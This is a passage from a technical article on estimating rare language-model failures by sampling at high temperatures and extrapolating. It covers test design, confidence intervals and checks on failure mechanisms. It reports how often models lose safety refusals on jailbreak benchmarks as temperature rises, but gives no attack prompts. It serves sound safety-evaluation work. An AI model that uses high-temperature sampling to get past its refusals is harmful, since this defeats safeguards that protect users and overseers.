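All seven predictions are too low. Five are within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate, which would be good enough for many purposes. The prediction for Qwen3.8-27B is too low by a factor of 4.3, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 6.2. These errors are large for an extrapolation from only T = 1.5 to T = 1.0, and they make the models look safer than they are.

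The formula predicts an error in this direction when prompts have different logit gaps, or when a second failure mode takes over at high temperature. Both could be happening here. The predictions were worst for the two models whose losses rose most sharply between T = 1.5 and T = 2.0. For Qwen3.8-27B, degenerate text made up as much as 7.2% of the responses in one group of WildJailbreak prompts at T = 2.0, so it probably accounts for some of the sharp rise. Llama's rise is harder to attribute to degenerate text. The share of its refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses, which excludes degenerate text, rose from 3.2% at T = 1.0 to 5.9% at T = 1.5 and 15.6% at T = 2.0.

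Llama also had the largest acceleration factor in the study, on a set of 103 refused prompts from JailbreakBench. The model lost about 3 of 1,030 refusals at T = 1.0, 14 at T = 1.5 and 82 at T = 2.0, so the factor was about 27. A line through the two higher temperatures predicts 0.4 lost refusals at T = 1.0. Three is a small count, so the true factor could easily be half or twice as large, but this is the only case here in which raising the temperature made a failure more than ten times as common.

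The closest published attempt at prediction uses Biroli's model, in which only part of the barrier to a harmful answer depends on temperature. Biroli measured failure rates over many randomly altered versions of each request, and the fitted model suggests why the average rises so slowly. The part of the barrier that depends on temperature varies between versions and is close to zero for some of them. If its average height for a request is h, the average failure rate is proportional to

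T / (T + h)

Doubling the temperature can therefore at most double the rate, however high the average barrier is, because most failures come from versions with low barriers, whose failure rates depend little on temperature. For a single fixed version, the model still predicts an exponential dependence on 1/T. A test that averages over wordings would then give a much smaller acceleration factor than a test of one prompt with a high barrier, even if both use the same language model and temperatures.

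Measured safety failure rates mostly stay flat or rise gently with temperature, and they are already above zero at T = 0 wherever some greedy responses fail. On WildJailbreak, doubling the temperature made lost refusals between 1.6 and 5.3 times as common, far less than the 10,000-fold increase needed to raise a rate of one in a million to one in a hundred.

But these failures were common enough to count, and rarer ones might rise more steeply with temperature. If a model is choosing between one safe token and one failing token, a failure rate of one in a million at T = 1.0 becomes one in a thousand at T = 2.0. Llama's results on WildJailbreak loosely fit this pattern, since it had the lowest loss rate at T = 1.0 and the steepest rise. But Gemma-4-12B had the second-lowest rate, and its losses only doubled. Howard and colleagues drew about 85,000 responses to refused prompts at each temperature,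 which is too few to measure a rate near one in a million, so the effect of temperature on such rare failures remains unmeasured.

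## Measured curves: reasoning and coding

The safety studies sampled each prompt too few times to trace its curve. Reasoning and coding tests are better suited to this, because software can grade the answers by running unit tests or comparing them with a known result. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, used about 14,000 hours of processor time to measure how often four open models solve individual questions in coding, mathematics and theory of mind (working out what characters in a story believe). They typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, and about 10,000 for some of the harder coding questions.

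### One peak per question

Almost every question followed one of two patterns. When the greedy answer was right, the failure rate started at zero and rose with temperature. When the greedy answer was wrong, the failure rate started at 100%, fell to a single minimum, and then rose again as the text broke down.

The analysis partly assumes the single peak, because Orly and colleagues fitted a flexible polynomial to each question's results but required every curve to have only one peak. They report that few questions departed from this pattern, and that sampling error could explain most of those that did. They also argue that two peaks would suggest two mechanisms favouring different temperatures. However, a single peak doesn't imply a single mechanism, since two mechanisms that work at similar temperatures could also produce one peak. Their fits don't test whether the log-odds are linear in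 1/T, because they chose not to assume a formula.

Two questions with the same failure rate at a high temperature can therefore have opposite limits as T approaches 0, with one failure rate going to 0 and the other to 1. Suppose question A has one correct token and 410 nonsense tokens, each 10 logits below it. On question B, a wrong token is 1 logit above the correct one and 10 logits above each of 100 nonsense tokens.

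| Failure rate | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0% | 0.00008% | 1.8% | 34% | 73% |
| Question B | 100% | 88% | 73% | 69% | 73% |

A tester who sampled only at T = 2 could not tell the questions apart. Sampling at T = 1.5 as well would show that they behave differently, but would not be enough to predict B's failure rate. A straight line in 1/T through B's log-odds at those two temperatures predicts a failure rate of 26% at T = 0.5, which is too low because the line keeps falling after the real curve turns upward.

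Orly and colleagues also describe a common type of question on which the greedy answer is wrong but the model does well at temperatures barely above zero. This could happen if a wrong first token led each of ten correct ones by just 0.05 logits. The failure rate would then be 9.5% at T = 1, 10% at T = 0.5 and 14% at T = 0.1, but 100% at T = 0.

### Flat averages over changing questions

The table shows average failure rates on LiveCodeBench, the coding benchmark that Orly and colleagues used. The averages leave out questions that a model solved less than 0.1% of the time even at its best temperature.

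| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.5% | 42.0% | 42.7% | 43.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 65.6% | 61.1% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 99.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 82.2% | 81.9% | 85.7% | 94.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 96.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Between T = 0.1 and T = 1.0, Qwen3-8B's average failure rate rose by only about one percentage point, but its failures were distributed differently across questions. The share of questions it would fail in all of 512 attempts fell from 24.6% to 4.5%. Since the average barely changed, the model must have become less reliable on other questions. The chance that one attempt fails and the next succeeds, averaged over questions, rose from 3.0% to 7.0%.

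The acceleration factor for the whole set was 1.03. Like the averages in the safety studies, this figure does not show the changes on individual questions. It is also a poor predictor of how a product with automatic retries would perform, because retrying helps far more when failures are spread over many questions than when the same questions fail every time.

The averages also provide another test of extrapolation. For GPT-OSS 20B, a line in 1/T through the log-odds at T = 1.5 and T = 2.0 predicts a failure rate of about 0.25% at T = 1.0, but the measured rate is 59.8%. Extending the line assumes that all failures disappear equally fast on cooling. Nearly all of the increase between T = 1.5 and T = 2.0 probably comes from text breaking down, whereas most failures at T = 1.0 are presumably ordinary wrong answers, which don't disappear on cooling. The correction for long responses, which uses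 −ln(1 − P) instead of the log-odds, raises the prediction only to 14%.

For Qwen3-8B, the same line predicts 32% at T = 1.0, which is closer to the measured 42.7%, but at T = 0.5 it predicts 9.6%, less than a quarter of the true rate. A tester could try to avoid these errors by counting broken text and coherent wrong answers separately, but the published results record only whether each answer passed.

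Smaller studies also report that average accuracy changes fairly little with temperature, but they can't show what happens on individual questions. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), for example, found accuracies of 31.4%, 32.1%, 32.1% and 29.5% at T = 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. It attributes the drop at T = 1.0 to incoherent reasoning, but with 156 trials at each temperature, the drop amounts to four fewer correct answers, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points.

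In *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025) had GPT-4 try to repair 20 faulty programs three times at each of three temperatures. Its success rate was 70.0% at T = 0, 66.7% at T = 0.5 and 61.7% at T = 1. Between T = 0 and T = 0.5, its successes rose from one to three on one program and fell from two to none on another. With three attempts per program, changes like these often happen by chance.

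Repetition loops became rarer in Farid's GPT-2 samples as the temperature rose, and the same can happen in a much larger model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to two bits each. Moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 reduced the share of answers with repetition loops from 28.8% to 18.0% and raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%.

### Whether hard questions need particular temperatures

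In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) claim that a model can solve some hard questions only at particular temperatures. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. For each question they drew one answer at T = 0 and 1,024 at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. But when they counted a question as solved if any answer at any temperature was right, the average score was 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 answers at T = 0.6 alone.

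The combined score uses 12 times as many attempts, so some of this gain would appear even if temperature had no effect. A question with a success rate of 0.1% at every temperature has a 36% chance of going unsolved in 1,024 attempts. It would look solvable at about eight of the 12 temperatures and impossible at the other four.

Wu and colleagues illustrate their claim with a competition problem about the zeros of a trigonometric function. The model solved it twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. These results are compatible with equal success rates, since two successes would then both fall at T = 0.7 about a quarter of the time. Even if the true rate at T = 0.9 were two in 1,024, a sample of that size would contain no successes 13.5% of the time.

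The paper also reports that the two successful answers at T = 0.7 reduced the problem to a list of simpler equations, while typical answers at T = 0.9 guessed the number of zeros from approximate positions. But the other 1,022 answers at T = 0.7 failed too, so a fair comparison would look at the failures at both temperatures. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of two in 1,024 from a rate half as high would take about 24,000 answers at each temperature.

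A control experiment by Wu and colleagues provides better evidence. They drew 13,312 answers from Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 for each of the 30 problems in one mathematics competition. These answers solved no more problems than the first 1,024 had, while a similar number spread over many temperatures solved two more. A problem with a 0.1% success rate at T = 0.7 would almost certainly have been solved in 13,312 attempts. Still, the result rests on two problems, and its strength depends on how often the other temperatures solved them, because one success in 11,000 attempts and none in 13,000 could come from the same success rate.

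The result also depends on GPT-5's judgement. When a competition problem had at most 32 correct answers in 1,024, GPT-5 checked the reasoning, and the researchers discarded answers it considered invalid. The larger sample at T = 0.7 produced correct answers to new problems, but GPT-5 rejected them as guesses. This check is reasonable, since lucky guesses and valid solutions come from different mechanisms. But if a problem was solved only once or twice, one or two mistaken rejections could make the problem look unsolvable.

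The data from Orly and colleagues support a weaker version of the claim. For each question, they found the range of temperatures at which the success rate is at least half its maximum. Harder questions had narrower ranges, but the width shrank only with the logarithm of difficulty. For Qwen3-8B, each tenfold increase in difficulty narrowed the range by about 0.39 on mathematics questions and 0.75 on theory-of-mind questions. The trend was much weaker for some other models. For Mistral 7B Instruct on mathematics questions, difficulty explained only about 2% of the variation in width.

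Questions of similar difficulty also shared many useful temperatures. In theory of mind, every difficulty group had a temperature that fell within the ranges of at least 83% of its questions. In mathematics, the share was lowest among the hardest questions, at between a third and two-thirds depending on the model. A well-chosen single temperature therefore gave most of the benefit of using several. With 512 attempts per coding question, Qwen3-8B solved 95.6% of questions at the best single temperature and 95.7% with the best mixture of temperatures. If many hard questions were each solvable only at their own temperature, the mixture should have done much better.

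Some of the narrowing may be noise, because a hard question's peak can depend on just a few correct answers. Orly and colleagues checked for this when they repeated the analysis varying min-p instead of temperature. They simulated questions that all had curves of the same shape, and the ranges still appeared to narrow as difficulty increased. In one of three experiments, the simulated narrowing was typically stronger than the measured narrowing.

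### Separating heat from unlikely tokens

Raising the temperature makes a model sample very unlikely tokens more often and also spreads probability more evenly among the plausible ones. The min-p experiments help separate these effects. Without truncation, Qwen3-0.6B answered about 6.6% of hard theory-of-mind questions correctly at T = 1.5 and about 1.8% at T = 2.0. With min-p thresholds that kept nearly the same tokens at both temperatures, it answered 9.7% correctly at T = 1.5 and 10.4% at T = 2.0. Most of the accuracy lost at higher temperatures therefore came from tokens that truncation removes.

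Matching the tokens in this way doesn't require access to the logits. When the software applies min-p after the temperature, a threshold m keeps every token whose logit is within −T ln m of the highest. A tester can keep the same tokens at a new temperature by choosing a threshold that leaves this product unchanged:

m_test = m_deploy^(T_deploy / T_test)

A product that uses a min-p of 0.05 at T = 1 should be tested with a min-p of about 0.22 at T = 2. Every token that can appear in the test could then appear in deployment after the same text. This removes one source of irrelevant failures, but raising the temperature may then speed up testing very little. In the experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, going from T = 1.5 to T = 2.0 with matched tokens changed the success rate by a factor of only 1.07.

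### From rare successes to rare failures

These studies mostly track rare successes rather than the rare failures a safety tester wants to predict. Such failures can behave like rare successes when they require coherent, specific text, such as working instructions for something dangerous. Their rate is then likely to rise and then fall as temperature increases, as in the earlier example of a 200-token harmful answer.

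Qwen3-0.6B's results on coding questions show how a peak in the curve could mislead an extrapolation. Its average success rate was 1.1% at T = 0.1, 4.7% at T = 0.5, 5.1% at T = 0.7, 3.6% at T = 1.0 and 0.3% at T = 1.5. The largest acceleration factor relative to T = 0.1 was therefore less than 5. A line through the log-odds at T = 1.0 and T = 1.5, plotted against 1/T, predicts a success rate of about 99% at T = 0.5, where the measured rate was 4.7%. A tester who saw a harmful behaviour become rarer from one test temperature to a higher one should suspect that both are past the peak.

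Wrong answers to easy questions behave differently, since almost any serious error produces one, and their rate approaches 100% at high temperatures. Orly and colleagues sampled many easy questions, but 1,500 answers without a failure only rule out failure rates above 0.2%. Their data therefore cannot show how a failure rate falls from one in a thousand to one in a million as the temperature drops, the part of the curve an accelerated test has to predict.

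The findings about hard questions stop at a similar point, because the analysis excludes questions with a peak success rate below 0.1%. Extending the logarithmic trend to events a thousand times rarer would be risky. The trend has to change somewhere, because a range that narrows by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in difficulty would eventually have no width.

Some of the successes may also come from guessing. Each theory-of-mind question has 15 options, and the grader accepts the first valid option in a response, so a random choice is right 6.7% of the time. Qwen3-0.6B's best results on the hard questions were only a few points higher. Qwen3-8B did best on its own hard theory-of-mind questions at T = 2.5, where its coding success rate had fallen to 33%. The high temperature may have made its choices more random, so that it gave a strongly favoured wrong answer less often. A correct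 answer at T = 2.5 could then have a different cause from a correct answer at T = 0.5.

The range of temperatures at which a model stays accurate also depends on its training. Du and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics problems, taking the most common of 128 answers as the model's answer. A base version of Mistral 7B stayed within two percentage points of its best accuracy from T = 0.3 to T = 0.7, while a version fine-tuned for mathematics did so from T = 0.5 to T = 1.5. If a developer compared the two at T = 1.2 to see whether fine-tuning had reduced errors, part of the difference would reflect the fine-tuned model's greater tolerance of high temperatures, which users at ordinary temperatures might never notice.

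The models in these experiments were also small, and most answered without long reasoning. In the mathematics and theory-of-mind tests, Orly and colleagues turned off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode and limited answers to at most 4,096 tokens. The curves of models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens may turn upward at lower temperatures.

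## Choosing test temperatures and sample sizes

Even if a failure follows the token-level law, so that its log-odds are linear in 1/T, and the tester counts every failure correctly, the tester still has to choose the test temperatures and the number of responses at each. These choices determine how precise the extrapolated rate is and how much a mistake about the law would affect it.

### Extrapolating from two temperatures

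Let L₁ be the log-odds of failure at the cooler test temperature T₁, and L₂ the log-odds at the hotter one, T₂. Extending the line through both points to the deployment temperature T₀ gives

L₀ = w₁L₁ − w₂L₂

w₁ = (1/T₀ − 1/T₂) / (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) and w₂ = w₁ − 1

With tests at T = 1.5 and T = 2, the estimated log-odds of failure at T = 1 are three times the log-odds at T = 1.5 minus twice the log-odds at T = 2. This is the same as cubing the odds at T = 1.5 and dividing by the square of the odds at T = 2. If chance error makes the measured odds at T = 1.5 too high by 10%, the estimated odds at T = 1 will be too high by 33%.

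When a tester draws n responses at a temperature where the failure rate is p, the measured log-odds have a variance of about 1/[np(1 − p)]. For rare failures, this is roughly one over the number of failures seen. The variance of the estimate is therefore

Var(L₀) ≈ w₁² / [n₁p₁(1 − p₁)] + w₂² / [n₂p₂(1 − p₂)]

or about 9/f₁ + 4/f₂ in this example, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of failures at T = 1.5 and T = 2. With 100 failures at each temperature, the variance is 0.13. Counting failures directly at T = 1 would give the same variance after about eight failures, so the 200 failures at high temperature are worth only eight at the deployment setting.

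In the earlier example, the logit gap is 12 and the true failure rate at T = 1 is 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. A tester sees 84 failures in 270,000 responses at T = 1.5 and 171 in 65,000 at T = 2. The log-odds of failure are −8.075 and −5.938, so the estimated log-odds at T = 1 are 3 × (−8.075) + 2 × 5.938 = −12.35, a rate of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. The standard error is √(9/84 + 4/171) = 0.36. Multiplying by 1.96 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 2.0, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is 30% too low, even though both counts are within about 7% of their expected values.

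### How many responses extrapolation saves

For a fixed total number of responses, the variance is lowest when the number at each temperature is proportional to w/√[p(1 − p)]. In the example, this puts 80% of the responses at T = 1.5. An equal split would need 37% more responses for the same precision, but a 70/30 split would need only 5% more.

Engineers use a simpler version of this rule when every measurement is equally precise. *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models* (Shat and Schwabe, 2021) gives the best share of measurements to take at the more stressful level as x/(1 + 2x), where x is the distance from use conditions to the nearer test level, divided by the distance between the two test levels. On the 1/T scale x is 2 here, so 40% of the measurements would go to T = 2. The extrapolated estimate would have (1 + 2x)² = 25 times the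 variance of an estimate from the same number of equally precise measurements at T = 1. A test of a language model needs an even larger share at the cooler test temperature because failures are rarer there.

With the best split, the number of responses needed for extrapolation is proportional to the square of w₁/√[p₁(1 − p₁)] + w₂/√[p₂(1 − p₂)]. For direct counting, it is proportional to 1/[p₀(1 − p₀)]. The table gives the saving, the number of responses needed for direct counting at T = 1 divided by the number needed for equally precise extrapolation.

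| Logit gap | Failure rate at T = 1 | Saving with T = 1.5 and 2 | Saving with T = 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 | 15 |
| 16 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 | 130 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 69 | 1,060 |

Extrapolation reduces the number of responses needed by much less than the acceleration factor. With a gap of 12, a failure is about 400 times more common at T = 2 than at T = 1, but extrapolation still needs a quarter as many responses as direct counting. With a gap of 7, it needs more responses than direct counting. For tests at T = 1.5 and T = 2, extrapolation needs fewer responses only when the failure rate at T = 1 is below about one in 4,200.

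Large savings therefore require very rare failures or very high temperatures. At T = 3, and often at T = 2, a model may no longer write coherent text, so most testers could not get the savings in the last column. Very rare failures also still take many responses to measure. For a gap of 16, estimating the rate to within a factor of two either way at 95% confidence takes about 4.3 million responses at T = 1.5 and T = 2. Few testers could collect the 71 million responses needed to check that estimate by direct counting.

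### What happens if the law is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that log-odds are linear in 1/T. Escobar and Meeker describe a way to test how much such an assumption matters. The analyst replaces the stress X, here the sampling temperature T, with its Box–Cox transformation, which is (Xᵏ − 1)/k, or ln X when k is zero. The analyst then repeats the extrapolation for several values of k, for example from −1 to 2. Setting k = −1 is equivalent to using 1/T, and setting k = 1 is equivalent to using T.

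The table applies four of these scales to the same two measured failure rates, 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at T = 1.5 and 2.5 × 10⁻³ at T = 2.

| Log-odds linear in | k | Predicted failure rate at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T | −1 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ln T | 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| T | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| T² | 2 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

All four lines pass through both measurements. Extrapolating in T instead of 1/T raises the predicted rate by a factor of 7.4, which is more than the test saves. The disagreement grows quickly at lower deployment temperatures, and at T = 0.7 the two predictions differ by a factor of about 380.

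The softmax formula supports a straight-line law in 1/T, but the line can curve for whole responses. A third test temperature can detect the curve, given enough data. At T = 1.25, the law in 1/T predicts a failure rate of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵, while the law in T predicts 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the law in T were true, a tester would need about 900,000 responses, optimally divided among the three temperatures, to have an 80% chance of rejecting the law in 1/T. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of two by counting failures at the deployment temperature would take 1.3 million responses.

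A quadratic curve in 1/T, fitted through T = 1.25, 1.5 and 2, lets the data determine the bend instead of assuming a straight line. Extending it to T = 1 gives the three log-odds weights of 4.2, −4.5 and 1.3. Even with the best split of responses among the three temperatures, the estimate then takes 3.7 times as many responses as direct counting. For a failure this common, high-temperature testing saves responses only if we assume a straight line.

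### Choosing the temperatures

Engineering guides give similar advice on choosing stress levels for tests. *An Overview of Accelerated Life Testing* (Liley, 2015) recommends keeping the highest stress within a range from which extrapolation is reasonable, setting the lowest as close as possible to normal conditions, and testing most of the units at the lowest stress. These rules also apply to sampling temperature, though some details differ.

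Under the variance formula, estimates are more precise when the tests include the hottest temperature at which the law still holds. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves that two test levels are enough for the most precise estimate in a statistical model like this one. When all the failure rates are below 50%, one of those levels should be the permitted level with the failure rate closest to 50%. For a language model, this is the highest temperature at which failures still come from the same process as in deployment.

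Choosing the cooler test temperature involves a compromise, because testing closer to the deployment temperature shortens the extrapolation but makes failures rarer. In the next table, the hotter test stays at T = 2 and the gap stays at 12. The last column shows how far the estimate would be too high if the law in 1/T were true but the tester fitted a line in T.

| Cooler test temperature | Share of responses there | Saving | Error from using T instead of 1/T |
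|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 98% | 1.9 | 1.7 times |
| 1.25 | 94% | 3.5 | 3.3 times |
| 1.5 | 80% | 3.9 | 7.4 times |
| 1.75 | 64% | 1.4 | 13 times |

The largest possible saving is 4.2, at about T = 1.4. Moving the cooler test from T = 1.5 to T = 1.25 takes 12% more responses but more than halves the error from choosing the wrong scale, so it is probably the better plan. Testing at T = 1.75 and T = 2 is worse in both respects, because temperatures so close together give little information about the slope.

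Simulations of hardware tests give similar plans. McGrath and Burke (2025), in *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests*, used an optimisation algorithm to choose the stress levels and the number of units at each. When the logarithm of lifetime was linear in stress, the best plan put 82 of 100 units at a low stress and 18 at the highest. The low stress was above the lowest available, at which 95% of the units would have survived the test. Plans within five units of this split performed about as well, but those more than ten units away were considerably worse.

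McGrath and Burke found that when the relationship was quadratic, the best plan had three stress levels, with about 70% of the units at the lowest, 20% in the middle and 10% at the highest. A common rule of thumb is to divide the units 4:2:1 from lowest stress to highest. Engineers often use three levels even when they expect a straight line, since two points can't show a bend. According to ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Test Plans*, plans with more levels rely less on the assumed relationship but are less convenient.

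Software that minimises only the variance can assign so few units to the middle level that they provide almost no check on the line. In an example from Minitab's *Optimum allocations test plans for Accelerated Life Test Plan*, the best division of 100 capacitors by this criterion is 63 at 85 degrees, 4 at 105 and 33 at 125.

For a language model, a 4:2:1 split among T = 1.25, 1.5 and 2 takes only about 8% more responses than the best split between T = 1.5 and T = 2 alone, and direct counting would take 3.6 times as many responses as the three-temperature plan. To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of two, the tester would draw about 205,000 responses at T = 1.25, 103,000 at T = 1.5 and 51,000 at T = 2, and expect 14, 34 and 127 failures respectively. If the law were linear in T, this plan would detect that only about a third of the time. It would still reveal a sharper bend, such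 as one caused by a second kind of failure that dominates at T = 2.

All these plans depend on failure rates that the tester doesn't yet know. McGrath and Burke note that every method of optimising an accelerated test has this problem, and that engineers usually solve it with a small preliminary test or data from a similar product. In the example, about 4,000 responses at T = 2 and 30,000 at T = 1.5 would produce around ten failures at each temperature, enough for a rough plan. If the model and settings stay the same, the tester can include these responses in the final estimate.

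### Confidence intervals for small counts

The usual 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem and works poorly for small counts. For three failures in 10,000 responses, it runs from −0.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, although a rate cannot be negative. If there are no failures, the interval shrinks to zero width at zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that, with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

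Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval adjusts the formula for small samples, and gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the three failures. The Bayesian interval assumes that every failure rate is equally likely before the data are seen. After k failures in n responses, the rate has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For the three failures, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least the stated coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice.

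The Bayesian method can also give an interval for an extrapolated rate. The tester draws a random failure rate from the Beta distribution for each of the two test temperatures, converts both rates to log-odds and combines them using the weights. After repeating this 10,000 times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With 84 and 171 failures, this interval is nearly the same as the one from the variance formula.

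With only a few failures, the starting assumption has a large effect because the extrapolation magnifies it. After three failures, the median of the Beta distribution is 22% above the observed rate. If those failures were at T = 1.5, which has a weight of 3, this difference would raise the extrapolated rate by about 80%. With no failures at the cooler temperature, the lower end of the interval depends almost entirely on the starting assumption, so only the upper end is useful.

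Hardware guidelines also set the minimum number of failures too low for this purpose. Minitab's *Stress levels for accelerated life test plans* suggests at least four expected failures at each stress level. Four failures at T = 1.5 and four at T = 2 would give a standard error of 1.8 in the log-odds at T = 1, so the 95% interval for the odds would extend a factor of 34 in each direction. About 100 failures at each temperature would reduce that factor to two.

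### Variation between prompts

A test usually covers many prompts, and the estimate also depends on which prompts the tester chose. More responses per prompt reduce the sampling noise, but only more prompts reduce the error from the choice of prompts. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the correlation between related questions tripled the standard error.

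When failures are rare, most of the variance in the estimated failure rate comes from the randomness of individual responses, unless each prompt has many responses. Suppose the average failure rate at T = 1.5 is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of twice that average. Randomness in the responses and differences between prompts then contribute equally to the variance at about 750 responses per prompt. Broadwater found that estimates stabilised after 20 to 50 responses per prompt, but the failure rates there were mostly several per cent. At a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, 50 responses to a prompt would contain no failures 98% of the time.

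The tester should use the same prompts at every test temperature so that errors from the choice of prompts partly cancel. Suppose the prompts are slightly harder than average, which raises the log-odds by 0.1 at both T = 1.5 and T = 2. The extrapolated log-odds then rise by 3 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the tester used different prompts at each temperature, independent errors of typical size 0.1 would produce an error of about 0.36 in the extrapolated log-odds.

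The tester can calculate a confidence interval that includes this variation with a bootstrap over prompts, which Broadwater used to compare temperatures. The tester randomly draws a new set of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's responses at all test temperatures together, then recalculates the extrapolated rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Each recalculation should extrapolate separately for groups of prompts with similar logit gaps.

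The bootstrap can only reuse prompts that are already in the test. If one prompt in 1,000 causes most of the failures in deployment, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including no such prompt, and resampling would not reveal the omission. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. A test with thousands of responses is still effectively a small sample if only three or four prompts failed. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution, and a tester could treat prompts the same way.

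Broadwater adds that the intervals would also be too narrow if repeated responses from a commercial service were not fully independent, for example because of temporary conditions on its servers.

### Adding uncertainty about the law

All of these intervals assume that the law is correct. Liley makes the same point about a test of motor insulation at 150 to 220°C. The estimated median life at 130°C was about 34,000 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 18,000 to 64,000 hours, but this interval assumes that the Arrhenius relation holds.

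For the test with 84 and 171 failures, the law in 1/T gives an interval from 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the law in T gives one from 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, which does not overlap the first. Drawing more responses at the same temperatures would narrow both intervals but would not show which law is right. The second interval is also narrower relative to its estimate, because a line in T magnifies sampling errors less. A narrow interval is therefore no evidence that the tester has chosen the correct law.

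A tester who cannot rule out either law should report a range that covers both, from 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 27. The same 335,000 responses drawn at T = 1 would include about two failures. The Wilson interval for two failures runs from 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 13, and requires no assumption about how the failure rate changes with temperature. At this failure rate, the accelerated test is more informative than direct counting only if the tester has independent reason to trust the law in 1/T.

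## Checking that the failures are the same at both temperatures

Evidence that failures at the test temperature come from the same process as those in deployment would be an independent reason to trust the law. This property is called mechanism invariance. No test at high temperature can prove it, but five checks can disprove it. Most of them compare failures from two or more test temperatures, so a tester can run them even when failures at the deployment setting are too rare to collect.

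### Sorting failures by mode

The simplest check is to read failed responses from each test temperature and sort them by failure mode. Reading 200 failures at each of two temperatures gives about an 80% chance of detecting a mode whose share of failures has grown from 10% to 20%. The tester then fits a separate line to each mode, comparing that mode's failures with the safe responses only.

The check passes if every failure mode that matters in deployment is common enough to count at each test temperature and its points fall on their own line. The mix of modes can change and the check can still pass, because modes with different slopes become more common at different speeds. The check fails if a mode's points curve away from a line, or if the mode that matters almost disappears at the hottest temperature, which could happen if gibberish crowds it out.

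Language models don't reliably identify gibberish, so Howard and colleagues used a separate detector in their study of refusals at high temperature. The detector flags a response if any stretch of 32 tokens is extremely improbable according to a small reference model, or if fewer than half of the response's four-word sequences are distinct. The second rule catches repetition, which the first would miss.

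Removing gibberish does not always straighten the curve. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses was 14.2% at T = 1.0, 18.6% at T = 1.5 and 28.4% at T = 2.0. Extrapolating the log-odds linearly in 1/T from the two higher temperatures gives 7.0% at T = 1.0, half the measured share. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives 0.7%, against a measured 3.2%. This share is a cruder measure than a failure rate, but the results suggest that gibberish was not the only reason these two models' curves bent.

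*Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) provides some direct evidence on whether failure modes change with temperature. Three open models each answered 240 short arithmetic problems, once under greedy decoding and four times at each of T = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 without truncation, for a total of 9,360 responses. Grover sorted the failures into wrong numbers, extra text, invented steps, refusals and incomplete answers.

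All of Qwen2.5-3B's failures were wrong numbers at every temperature. Mixtral-8x7B's mix of failures was also fairly stable, with about 57% wrong numbers, 22% invented steps and 12% to 17% extra text. OLMoE-7B had no training in following instructions. Nearly all its failures under greedy decoding were extra text, but small shares of invented steps and refusals appeared as the temperature rose.

These results are weak evidence that failures in an accelerated test at high temperature would have the same causes as failures at deployment settings. The models got only 4% to 30% of the answers right, so failures were common, and no temperature was above 1.0. Mixtral's failure rate was about 70% at every temperature, so raising the temperature added almost no failures that could have had a different cause. Grover also does not explain how responses were assigned to categories. A category such as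 "wrong number" describes the form of a failure rather than its cause, so it could include both a misunderstood problem and a mistyped digit.

### Repetitive and incoherent text

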